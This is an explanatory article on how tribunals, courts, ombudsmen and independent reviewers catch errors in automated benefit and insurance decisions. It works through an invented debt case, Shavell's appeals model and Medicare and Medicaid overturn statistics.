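# When external review catches errors in automated decisions

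## What is external review, and how can it catch an automated error?

External review is the examination of a decision by a body or person independent of the organisation that made it. Tribunals, courts, ombudsmen, regulators, auditors and independent doctors were reviewing decisions long before governments, insurers and online platforms began using software to make many of them. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely settles, using fixed rules or a statistical model. It may stop a pension, refuse an operation, close an account or raise a debt.

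An automated decision can involve simple software, and a person can still take part in it. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, counts benefit and tax calculators as a basic form of automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, applies the term "automated system" to any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision, including one that only recommends an outcome or fetches data from elsewhere. Even when an official signs the decision, they may add very little if they approve whatever the screen shows.

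### A debt notice, from letter to correction

In an invented case, Ruth Keane works in a warehouse and draws a benefit of 600 a month, which she loses in any month when she earns more than 1,000. From January to March she earns 900 a month, but her employer's payroll breaks down, so she receives all 2,700 in March. The law in her country counts earnings in the month the work was done, but the benefit agency's software counts them in the month they were paid. The software compares tax records with benefit records overnight, finds 2,700 recorded for March, and issues a notice for a debt of 600, which no official reads before it goes out.

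Ruth knows that she never earned more than 900 in a month, so she asks the agency to look again. An officer opens the same record, sees the same 2,700 and confirms the debt. This is internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. It fails here because the officer checks the software's answer against the software's own data.

Ruth then applies to a tribunal within the time limit, and it accepts her application. The tribunal looks at her payslips and a letter from her employer, reads the statute, and decides that she owes nothing. The agency deletes the debt and repays the instalment it has already taken. Other people with late wages keep getting notices, because nobody has changed the rule.

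### Who the reviewers are

Ruth went to a merits tribunal, which decides afresh what the correct decision is, on the facts and the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that in Australia's system the tribunal takes the place of the original decision-maker. It may use evidence that the agency never had, and its decision binds the agency. A court on judicial review asks a narrower question, whether the decision was lawful. If it wasn't, the court usually sends the matter back rather than making a new decision itself, so a win in court would have sent Ruth back to the agency for a second decision.

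An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration, and sometimes opens an investigation without a complaint. They usually issue findings and recommendations, which the organisation can decline. An independent medical reviewer, a clinician with no tie to the insurer, reads the patient's records and judges whether the treatment the insurer refused was medically necessary. A regulator enforces laws, such as data protection or insurance law, across many organisations, and may have the power to demand records, order changes or impose fines. An auditor examines a whole system or a sample of its decisions, but does not settle individual complaints.

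### Where errors come from

Ruth's notice was wrong because a rule in the software misstated the law, but it could have been wrong for other reasons. Her employer might have typed 2,700 instead of 270 (wrong data). The wages might have belonged to another Ruth Keane with the same birthday (a wrong match). A statistical model might have marked her as a probable cheat because she resembled past cheats (a bad prediction). Or the data and the rule might both have been right, but Ruth might have spent March in hospital. The law lets the agency waive a debt in that situation, but the software has no field for it.

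In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used incomplete Home Office travel records to look for people who had left the country and were still drawing Child Benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the records showed an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland, over the land border, could look like an emigrant. The process was only partly automated. The Home Office matched the records, and HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payment at once in each. Of the matches HMRC investigated, 38% proved ineligible, while 59% either proved eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. The 59% is not an exact error rate, because HMRC had by then begun to accept confirmation by telephone without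 documents. A National Audit Office press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, reports that over 8,000 genuine claimants lost payments without warning.

Matching can also go wrong even when every record is accurate and belongs to the right person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to settle early what words such as "spouse" and "income" mean in each system that exchanges data. If one database holds income earned and another holds income received, software can combine two accurate entries and produce a false result.

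In an Australian scheme for job seekers, an automated rule misstated the law. The law had required officials to reduce or cancel the income support of people who persistently missed appointments and other compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament made these penalties discretionary, so that someone had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the computer system stayed the same. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 job seekers lost their income support automatically, without that consideration, and the quality checks of both responsible agencies missed the error. Officials were meant to judge whether the person had an excuse, but the cancellation that followed was automatic.

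Bad predictions are harder to identify. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. Gontarz (2023), in *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making*, relays a finding that in some cases a disability, or being a single mother, was enough to put a person in the profile with the least help. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, though staff make the decisions. In IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. That figure covers the department's reviews in general, so it doesn't measure the new model's performance, but it gives a baseline that the model ought to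 beat.

Software mishandles exceptional cases, and better data will not fix this. Gontarz describes source code as rigid and unable to weigh open terms such as "public interest" or "justified exemption". A programmer can add a field for hospital stays, but it won't cover the next claimant, who spent the month with a dying parent.

Errors from all five sources can be divided into one-off and systematic errors. A one-off error, such as a mistyped wage, affects one decision. A systematic error is in a rule, model or data source and recurs in every similar case. The source alone does not determine which kind an error is. For example, one wrong date of birth is a one-off error, but travel data that never show a land crossing are wrong in the same way for everyone who crosses by land. Automation makes systematic errors more dangerous because of the volume of decisions involved. The Commonwealth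 Ombudsman warns that a single design error could produce a very large number of incorrect decisions.

What a reviewer is placed to notice follows from what that reviewer normally looks at.

| Reviewer | Well placed to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Merits tribunal | Wrong data, wrong matches and exceptional facts in the case before it; a misstated rule, if someone questions the rule | A poor model, whose failures show only over many cases |
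| Court on judicial review | A rule that departs from the statute; a discretion that nobody exercised | Wrong facts |
| Ombudsman | A common cause behind many complaints; a gap between law and system | Errors about which nobody complains, unless the office looks unprompted |
| Independent medical reviewer | A patient whose condition the general rule does not fit; missing clinical data | The same refusal sent to other patients |
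| Regulator | Unlawful use of data, or unequal treatment of groups, across organisations | The particular facts of one person's case |
| Auditor | Systematic errors in data, matching, rules or models | Circumstances that no record contains |

### The chain from error to correction

For a wrong decision to end in a correction by Ruth's route, five things have to happen in turn. Someone notices the error. Someone challenges the decision. The reviewer admits the challenge. The reviewer recognises the error. The organisation carries out the correction. The share of wrong decisions that end in correction is then a product:

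P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(challenged | noticed) × P(admitted | challenged) × P(recognised | admitted) × P(carried out | recognised)

The upright bar means "given". Each probability applies only to the wrong decisions that have passed through the earlier links, so the links need not be independent. The formula leaves out other routes to correction, such as an organisation finding its own mistake or an auditor coming across it.

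In a hypothetical case where each of the five links has a probability of 0.9, the chain corrects 0.9⁵, or 59%, of wrong decisions. If the last link's probability is 0.1 instead, the chain corrects only 6.6%. Improving the other four links can't raise this above 10%, because a product of probabilities never exceeds its smallest factor. Making one of them perfect raises it to 7.3%, while doubling the last link's probability raises it to 13%. So people who reach a tribunal can have a high success rate (appeal statistics measure something close to the fourth link) even when only a tiny share of errors is corrected.

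Cases are likely to drop out at the start. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the emergence of a dispute into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Naming and blaming together make up the first link here, and claiming is the second. They held that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early, before any institution hears of them. They were writing about disputes in general, decades before the systems discussed here, but automation strengthens the point. A job seeker in the Australian scheme could see from her bank balance that the money had stopped, but not that the law now required someone to think about her circumstances and that nobody had.

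Whether a reviewer accepts a case depends on legal details that an applicant may never have considered: the time limit, her standing (the legal entitlement to bring a challenge), and whether the reviewer may hear that kind of decision. Automation adds a complication, because some Australian statutes let an official replace the system's decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells those who commission legislation to consider whether the replacement is open to merits review. If the drafters forget, an official who replaces a decision to help someone could cut off that person's access to the tribunal.

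The fourth link requires the reviewer to see the fault. In Ruth's case, a payslip and a statute were enough. Gontarz doubts that administrative courts have the expertise to find faults in less transparent systems. Publishing the rules helps only in part because, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman points out, it doesn't show that the code applies them correctly.

People tend to take for granted that an agency will act on a reviewer's finding. In August 2024 the Australian tribunal's decision in a case known as FTXB cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. The dispute was about the method, whether a person or a computer applied it. In October the department announced that it would instead review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman recorded in a postscript. An ombudsman's own findings take effect only if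 the agency agrees to act on them. In the job seekers' case, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted every recommendation on the day the ombudsman published them, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR undertook to remove automated decision-making where the law requires and to compensate people who had suffered from unlawful cancellations.

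The formula treats decisions one at a time, so it fits systematic errors poorly. Suppose that the fault behind Ruth's notice affects 200 people, and that each has a 2% chance of reaching a tribunal that recognises it. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds and exposes the error is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The true figure is probably lower, because everyone gets the same obscure letter and the cases are therefore not quite independent. Even if the error is exposed, on average only four people win, and the other 196 depend on whether the agency applies the ruling to them.

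### What independence adds

An outside reviewer has no stake in the first decision. The officer who rechecked Ruth's file worked for the agency that had raised the debt, perhaps under a target for recovering money, and reversing the decision would have meant telling colleagues that their system was wrong. The tribunal faced none of these pressures. It also had new evidence, which may matter more. Even an unbiased officer would have confirmed the debt from the tax record alone, but the payslips settled the matter in minutes.

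Neither advantage is guaranteed. An outsider who receives only the agency's file sees what the agency saw, and can be just as prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. An outsider may also lack the power to decide. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), under some new Australian assessment programs a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, even a wholly independent reviewer could be unable to correct a systematic error. In Ruth's case, the same software would process her 2,700 again and produce the same debt.

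The outside bodies were also not the first to find the errors in the two large cases above. DEWR paused the main group of cancellations in July 2024, almost five months before its staff briefed the Commonwealth Ombudsman. HMRC changed its process in October and November 2025, after a surge of calls from claimants and reports in the press, and the National Audit Office published its investigation the following June. The outside bodies established what had gone wrong and put it on the public record, but only after thousands of families had had their payments stopped.

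## Which wrong decisions reach an outside reviewer?

An outside reviewer usually sees only the cases that somebody brings. Steven Shavell gave a well-known economic account of why people bring them in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He started from the idea that the losing party often has information about whether the first decision was wrong. If mainly wronged people appeal, a higher tribunal can correct many errors while hearing few cases, and that may cost less than making every first decision more carefully. Shavell used the same point to explain why legal systems let the losing party start an appeal rather than having the higher tribunal choose cases itself.

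### When an appeal is worth the trouble

In the model, a person appeals if the chance of winning (p) times the gain from winning (G) exceeds the cost of appealing (c):

p × G > c

Suppose the tribunal in Ruth Keane's country cancels 80% of the wrong debts that people appeal, but also 10% of the correct ones. An appeal costs 100 in lost wages and travel. Before that cost, appealing a wrong debt of 600 is worth 0.8 × 600, or 480, on average.

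| Debt | Average return if the debt is wrong | Average return if the debt is correct | Who appeals at a cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 9 | Nobody |
| 600 | 480 | 60 | Only people with wrong debts |
| 6,000 | 4,800 | 600 | Everybody |

When the debt is 600, everyone who was wrongly charged appeals, and nobody who owes the money does. When it is 90, wrong debts stand because appealing costs more than paying. When it is 6,000, even people who owe the money appeal, so the tribunal has to look for errors among many correct decisions.

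In theory, a government can get people to appeal wrong decisions and not correct ones by changing what an appeal costs. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) states that the cost must be below the return to a person with a wrong decision and above the return to a person with a correct one. If the cost is too low, the government adds a fee, and if it is too high, it pays a subsidy. For the debt of 90, any subsidy between 28 and 91 would bring in the wrong debts and keep out the correct ones. For the debt of 6,000, the fee must be between 500 and 4,700. Ruth lives on low wages and a benefit of 600 a month, so a fee of that size might stop her however sure she was of winning. The arithmetic assumes that people can pay in advance for an appeal that is worth making.

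Edward Schwartz had raised a different difficulty in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. If only wronged people appeal, a judge could infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong and reverse it without studying the case. Once judges did that, people whose cases had been decided correctly would start appealing too, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Shavell replied that judges don't reason this way. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that it would look unseemly for an appeal judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for the ruling, and that doing so might be grounds for reversal.

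All this assumes that people can tell whether the decision they received is wrong, and automation threatens that assumption. Ruth could tell, because she knew what she had earned each month. Suppose instead that she had no way to check, and put the chance of a mistake at 5%. She would then estimate her chance of winning at 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%, which on a debt of 600 is worth 81, and she would not appeal. If she put the chance of a mistake at 20%, she would value an appeal at 144 and go ahead. But someone who really owes 600, and has the same letter and the same doubts, would reach the same answer. Either both appeal or neither does, so who appeals doesn't help the tribunal find the errors.

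Whether people can recognise a wrong decision depends on the kind of error. A mother at home in Belfast knows that she has not emigrated, even if travel records suggest she has, and many people in her position phoned HMRC. Someone whom a statistical model has scored badly cannot tell, because nothing in her own life shows her what the score should have been. A misprogrammed rule can be almost as hard to detect, as it was for the Australian job seekers, especially if the person affected assumes that the decision was made by an official rather than by software.

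Small systematic errors can also go unchallenged because each person weighs only her own gain. If one software fault gives 200 people a wrong debt of 90 each, they lose 18,000 between them, yet on the figures above none of them has reason to appeal. If the law allowed a single challenge on behalf of all 200, whoever brought it would weigh the full 18,000.

### Who may bring the challenge

People who receive a wrong decision about their own benefit usually have standing to challenge it. Standing is harder to establish when the error is in a file and has not yet had any effect. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a credit-reporting company whose software compared people's first and last names, but not their dates of birth, with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez learned that his file had an alert when a dealer refused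 to sell him a car, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts.

By five votes to four, the Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages for the company's careless matching, because it had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because no third party had received their equally misleading files in the period at issue. The majority saw no concrete harm in an inaccurate file that stayed inside the company, and compared it to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The majority also cited the lack of evidence that these people had known about the alerts. Fewer than a quarter of the people whom the same fault affected could therefore bring that claim. The ruling concerned damages in federal courts, and Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that state courts might still hear such cases.

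Dutch law lets an association or foundation sue to protect the interests its own statutes commit it to defend, without having to find an injured individual. Civil society organisations used this right to challenge SyRI, a system that linked data from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI only flagged people, and officials then decided whether to investigate. The state had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so those with most reason to complain were badly placed to do so.

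In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The organisations won without proving that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The court ruled on whether the legislation was lawful, and it could not measure how often the flags were wrong because the state had not disclosed the risk model.

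### A refused grant in South Africa

Organisations also brought the case against South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, this time over decisions made largely by software. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley has described how the scheme worked. The South African Social Security Agency launched the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, a group the government estimated at about 18.3 million. The grant later paid 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month. Regulations issued in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the software's decision as final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income.

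Both checks could repeat the same errors across the country. One income test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, so a loan or money held for a relative could count as earnings. Errors and old entries in the databases could make an unemployed person look employed. The number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the new application process. Some of the people who dropped out may not have qualified, so the fall isn't a count of wrongful refusals.

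Refused applicants could appeal only online, which excluded people without a phone, data or help, who were among the most likely to be destitute. The organisations that went to court also complained that applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. If they were right about the rules, a woman whose sister had lent her 500 rand could appeal but could not prove the loan. The reviewer would be in the same position as the officer who rechecked Ruth's debt.

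The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, sued in July 2023, joined by the campaigning movement #PayTheGrants. South Africa's constitution allows people to sue over its bill of rights in the public interest, so the case did not need a refused applicant who could afford to litigate over 370 rand a month. The two groups argued that the regulations and the procedure irrationally and unfairly denied assistance to millions of people entitled to it. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and to social security.

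The government appealed, and by August 2026, more than four years after the regulations came in, the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not heard the case. Gaffley warns that a government victory could set a precedent that puts digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards, unless the Constitutional Court intervenes. The litigation overcame the problem of small individual stakes, but it reached the automated checks only after they had been refusing people for years.

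### Barriers before the tribunal

Even a person who has noticed an error, wants to challenge it and has standing may not get a hearing. In the United Kingdom, someone who disagrees with a benefit decision generally has to go through mandatory reconsideration, an internal review by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), before going to the independent tribunal. Officials make most of the judgments in these disputes, particularly on disability benefits, so the British cases show how the barrier works but provide little evidence about software.

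The route to outside review can be blocked altogether when the complaint is about a rule. In the Upper Tribunal's *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), a man disputed how the Department for Work and Pensions had calculated the housing part of his Universal Credit in April 2024. An official multiplied his weekly rent of £168.02 by 48, because he had four rent-free weeks a year, then divided the result by 12 and took off a deduction for a spare bedroom. The man said she should have applied a different paragraph of the regulations and used the monthly figure he had already supplied. On 2 May he asked for a mandatory reconsideration, but the department replied that it could not raise one because the method of calculation was government policy.

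The tribunal's rules required him to send a reconsideration notice with his appeal, but he had none because there had been no reconsideration. In October 2024 the First-tier Tribunal struck out the appeal, though it accepted that the missing reconsideration was not his fault. The Upper Tribunal restored the appeal, and the department's own representative supported this. It held that the department had done all the law required before an appeal when it looked at his request and refused to change anything, whether or not it issued a notice, and that the First-tier Tribunal should have waived the requirement to send one. The Upper Tribunal then sent the case back for a hearing on the rent. More than a year after the decision, no outside reviewer had considered whether the sum was right.

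AP's complaint was about a fixed formula of the kind software applies to everyone. An official cannot change the formula, and may in good faith treat the complaint as an objection to policy rather than to a decision. Officials are much less likely to treat a claimant's report of a mistyped figure that way. Compulsory internal review can therefore keep systematic errors in particular from reaching an outside reviewer.

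Delay is a less visible barrier to review. In October 2026 the department had 88,500 mandatory reconsiderations outstanding for Universal Credit and 71,000 for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). These figures don't measure how long each person waits. The wait is longer at the next stage, appeal. Toth's *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules* reported an average wait of nine months for a decision on a benefit appeal, with 129,000 cases pending. In the terms of Shavell's model, waiting adds to the cost of an appeal, especially for people with no savings to live on in the meantime.

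Deadlines also keep some wrong decisions from reaching an outside reviewer, because they run whether or not the person knows about the error. A British claimant normally has a month to ask for reconsideration, and the department can accept a late request up to 13 months after the decision. The department used to maintain that if it refused a late request, the claimant had no right to appeal to a tribunal. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, brought a test case, and in 2017 three Upper Tribunal judges declared this restriction unlawful, according to the claimants' barristers in Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* (2017).

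A software fault can run for years before anyone finds it, so the 13-month limit may still be too short. British law lets a claimant ask at any time for the correction of an "official error", roughly a mistake by the department to which the claimant did not contribute. In October 2025 another three-judge panel, in the Upper Tribunal's *TR & Anor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, considered what right of appeal follows when a claimant asks after the 13 months. Garden Court North Chambers' *Social security appeal rights strengthened by major appeal court decision* explains that such a request can in principle lead to a full merits appeal, even if the claim of official error eventually fails. The chambers acted for one of the claimants, so this reading comes from the side that wanted more access. If it is correct, people who learn late of a programming error could still appeal, but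 each of them would have to find out about the error and ask for a correction.

Whether people meet a time limit also depends on the letter that announces the decision, and one bad template can mislead everybody who receives it. *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, describes two examples from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Pennsylvania's template for denial notices left out the patient's right to a state hearing after an unsuccessful appeal to the insurer. Another state found that its insurers' notices gave no deadline for requesting a hearing. Faulty notices like these can keep wrong refusals from reaching anyone who could reverse them.

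### Sending cases on automatically

The person affected by the decision faces all these barriers. A government can remove some of them through automatic referral, which sends a case to an outside reviewer without anyone having to ask. American health insurance allows a rough comparison, because two large public programmes use private insurers and only one of them refers cases automatically.

In both programmes, insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. A patient or doctor who disagrees with a refusal appeals first to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, an insurer that upholds its refusal must send the case to an independent review entity, which can order it to authorise the care. In Medicaid managed care, where private insurers run the coverage for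 a state, the patient has to request a state hearing. To do this, the patient must know that hearings exist, meet a deadline, gather records, present a case to a hearing officer and wait up to 90 days. In 2019, 14 of the 37 states that the HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed also offered an outside medical review, but only on request.

The inspector general's 2019 figures cover 115 Medicaid insurance plans, which refused about 2.2 million requests. The 2025 figures cover the largest insurers and come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes fully or partly.

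| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate at the insurer's own appeal stage, 2019 | 82% | 36% |
| Overturn rate at the insurer's own appeal stage, 2025 | 67% | 47% |
| Upheld refusals that went to an outside reviewer, 2019 | All, automatically | 2% to a state hearing; 5% to outside medical review, where states offered it |
| Overturn rate of the outside reviewer, 2019 | 9% | 38% at state hearings; 46% at outside medical review |

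The bottom two rows fit Shavell's model well. Reviewers overturn more than a third of cases when patients choose which ones go outside, but about one in eleven when every case goes. Automatic referral still reverses more refusals overall. Out of every 1,000 refusals that an insurer upholds, it leads to about 90 reversals, compared with about 23 for outside medical review on request and about 8 for state hearings. A programme that judged its reviewers by their success rate would therefore favour letting patients choose, even though this leads to fewer reversals. The pools differ, since Medicare insurers had already reversed most of the refusals that patients appealed. That ought to leave fewer errors for the outside reviewer to find, so the advantage of automatic referral may be larger than this comparison shows. However, automatic referral also requires the reviewer to read about 910 files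 in which it changes nothing.

Automatic referral might also change what insurers do before any outsider sees a case. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argued that the threat of an appeal leads decision-makers to decide better, and that it uses few resources when they can foresee which decisions would provoke one. The inspector general suggested that a similar "sentinel effect" might help explain the gap between 82% and 36%. An insurer that knows an independent doctor will read the file may review its own refusal more carefully and reverse it sooner. KFF repeats this suggestion for the 2025 gap between 67% and 47%.

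It is reasonable to guess that automatic referral to outside review leads insurers to reverse more of their own refusals, and the figures for individual insurers give this some support. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but no more than 48% in Medicaid and 54% on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic referral. Generally lenient or careless management can't explain the difference, since the company is the same in each case. Other figures count against the guess. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid, despite the lack of automatic referral. Within Medicare Advantage, where every insurer faces the same rule, Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40%.

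Other explanations could account for part or all of the gap. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the appeal supplied a document missing from the doctor's first request. If that happens more often among Medicare patients, their overturn rate will be higher without any extra scrutiny by the insurer. Patients in the two programmes also differ in age, illness, income and the treatments they need, so those who appeal in Medicare Advantage may have stronger cases. The gap also shrank from 46 points to 20 between 2019 and 2025, although one programme had automatic referral in both years and the other did not. Some of that change may be due to the data, because the 2025 figures cover a different set of insurers and leave out urgent requests and prescription drugs. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages, so a high rate could be based on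 thousands of cases or a few dozen. The percentages also combine refusals that software largely settled with refusals that a person made.

A better test would follow the same insurers before and after their state introduced automatic referral, and compare them with insurers in states that did not. The inspector general recommended that the federal agency in charge of both programmes require automatic outside review throughout Medicaid managed care. The agency did not say whether it agreed.

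But Medicare's rule applies only after somebody appeals to the insurer. In the Medicaid plans, patients or their doctors appealed 11% of refusals in 2019, and KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* (2023) suggests that many patients who didn't appeal may not have known they could. KFF's later analysis describes appeals as rare in Medicare Advantage too. An insurer that expects outside review only of appealed refusals has a reason to reconsider those carefully, but much less reason to be careful with the first refusal, since most patients will accept it. The high overturn rate in Medicare Advantage is consistent with that behaviour. To make insurers more careful with first decisions, a referral rule would have to cover some refusals that nobody has appealed, for instance by sending the outside reviewer a random sample of them.

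## What do overturn rates show about errors?

An insurer can lose four appeals in five without four in five of its refusals being wrong, because reviewers see only the decisions that somebody challenged, often have documents that the first decision-maker never had, and make mistakes of their own.

Suppose two agencies in Ruth Keane's country each send out 1,000 debt notices, 100 of them wrong. The same tribunal hears appeals against both and, as before, cancels 80% of the wrong debts and 10% of the correct ones. Appealing against the first agency costs a day's wages, so only 50 people with wrong debts and 10 with correct ones appeal. The tribunal cancels 41 of the 60 debts, or 68%. At the second agency, a free advice service appeals against every notice, and the tribunal cancels 170 of 1,000, or 17%. Both agencies have an error rate of 10%, but the first agency's overturn rate is four times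 as high, even though the tribunal corrected half as many of its errors (40, compared with 80).

Of the second agency's 170 cancellations, 90 were mistakes by the tribunal, which released people from debts they really owed. When most of the decisions in front of a reviewer are correct, wrong reversals can outnumber right ones even if the reviewer seldom errs. The general relation is:

overturn rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

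Here q is the share of challenged decisions that are wrong, s is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of correct challenged decisions that the reviewer reverses. Appeal statistics give only the overturn rate, not q, s or f separately. Even q would not show how many unchallenged decisions are wrong.

Overturn rates are also harder to interpret when appeals include new documents. An insurer might refuse an operation because the surgeon forgot to send a scan, then approve it on appeal when the scan arrives. The refusal delayed an operation the patient needed, but it was correct given the documents on file, so an engineer checking the insurer's software would find no fault.

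Insurers often give this explanation. When federal inspectors criticised refusals of care in June 2026, the insurers' trade association AHIP replied that the inspectors had disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This explanation is true of some refusals but not all. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed individual files for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) and found that some requests that insurers had said lacked enough documentation already had sufficient medical records in the file.

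### How many errors do appeals miss?

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. Multiplying these rates gives 9.3% of all refusals reversed, or about 380,000.

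Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, and nobody knows how many of them were wrong. Call the error rate among them e. If every reversal corrected an error, and every refusal that the insurer upheld was right, then

share of errors caught = 0.093 ÷ (0.093 + 0.885 × e)

| Error rate among unappealed refusals (e) | Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | Share of all wrong refusals that appeals caught |
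|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73,000 | 84% |
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 20% | 726,000 | 34% |
| 40% | 1,451,000 | 21% |
| 80.7% | 2,928,000 | 11.5% |

An overturn rate of 80.7% is therefore compatible with appeals that catch most errors and with appeals that catch about one in nine. The bottom row shows what would happen if people appealed at random, so that unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. Shavell's model predicts that appeals would catch a larger share of errors than this, provided that people can recognise a wrong refusal and know how to appeal. HHS OIG noted that in 2015 Medicare's administrators cited 45% of the insurance contracts they audited for denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information.

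Assuming that every reversal corrected an error probably overstates the share of errors caught. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that losing before the independent reviewer harms a plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. To avoid that, some insurers may reverse denials they still think were correct. If a quarter of the reversals did not correct an error, the share of errors caught would fall from 51% to 44% in the 10% row, and from 21% to 16% in the 40% row.

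Hardly any of this was external review, because the appeals went to the insurer first. The insurers upheld about 91,000 refusals, which were then automatically referred to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer reversed 9% of them, as it did in 2019, it corrected about 8,000, or 0.2% of the year's refusals. These totals do not separate refusals decided largely by software from those made by a person.

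A low overturn rate can also mislead, by making insurers look more accurate than they are. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* covers the plans that people buy for themselves on the federal insurance exchange. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and the insurers upheld 66% of the denials under appeal. These insurers aren't necessarily more accurate than the Medicare insurers, because a typical appeal to them may concern something quite different from a refused hospital stay. They cited lack of medical necessity for only 5% of denials and administrative reasons for 25%.

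The calculation also leaves out wrong approvals, since patients don't appeal when an insurer agrees to pay. AHIP's spokesman raised this point in InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. He cited the inspector general's estimate that traditional, government-run Medicare spent $5.7 billion in 2013 on inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. An insurer that approved every request would have no denials to overturn, even if many of its approvals were wrong.

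### The naviHealth refusals

The inspector general's two reports of June 2026 contain one of the highest overturn rates on record for a large insurance programme. They cover 19 insurers in a single month, June 2024. These insurers had 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The requests were for care after a hospital stay in three kinds of facility. Skilled nursing facilities give short-term nursing and therapy, rehabilitation facilities treat people recovering from strokes or brain injuries, and long-term care hospitals take patients with several serious conditions.

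| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Refusals appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed refusals that the insurer reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversed refusals per 1,000 requests | 21 | 72 | 84 |

The top three rows come from the inspector general's data, and the bottom row multiplies them together. Nursing facilities have by far the worst problem when judged by overturn rate. But patients who requested a long-term care hospital were four times as likely to receive a refusal that the insurer later withdrew, because insurers refused so many more of those requests. Delay matters in all three settings. KFF reports that patients whose first request failed waited an average of between five and six extra days.

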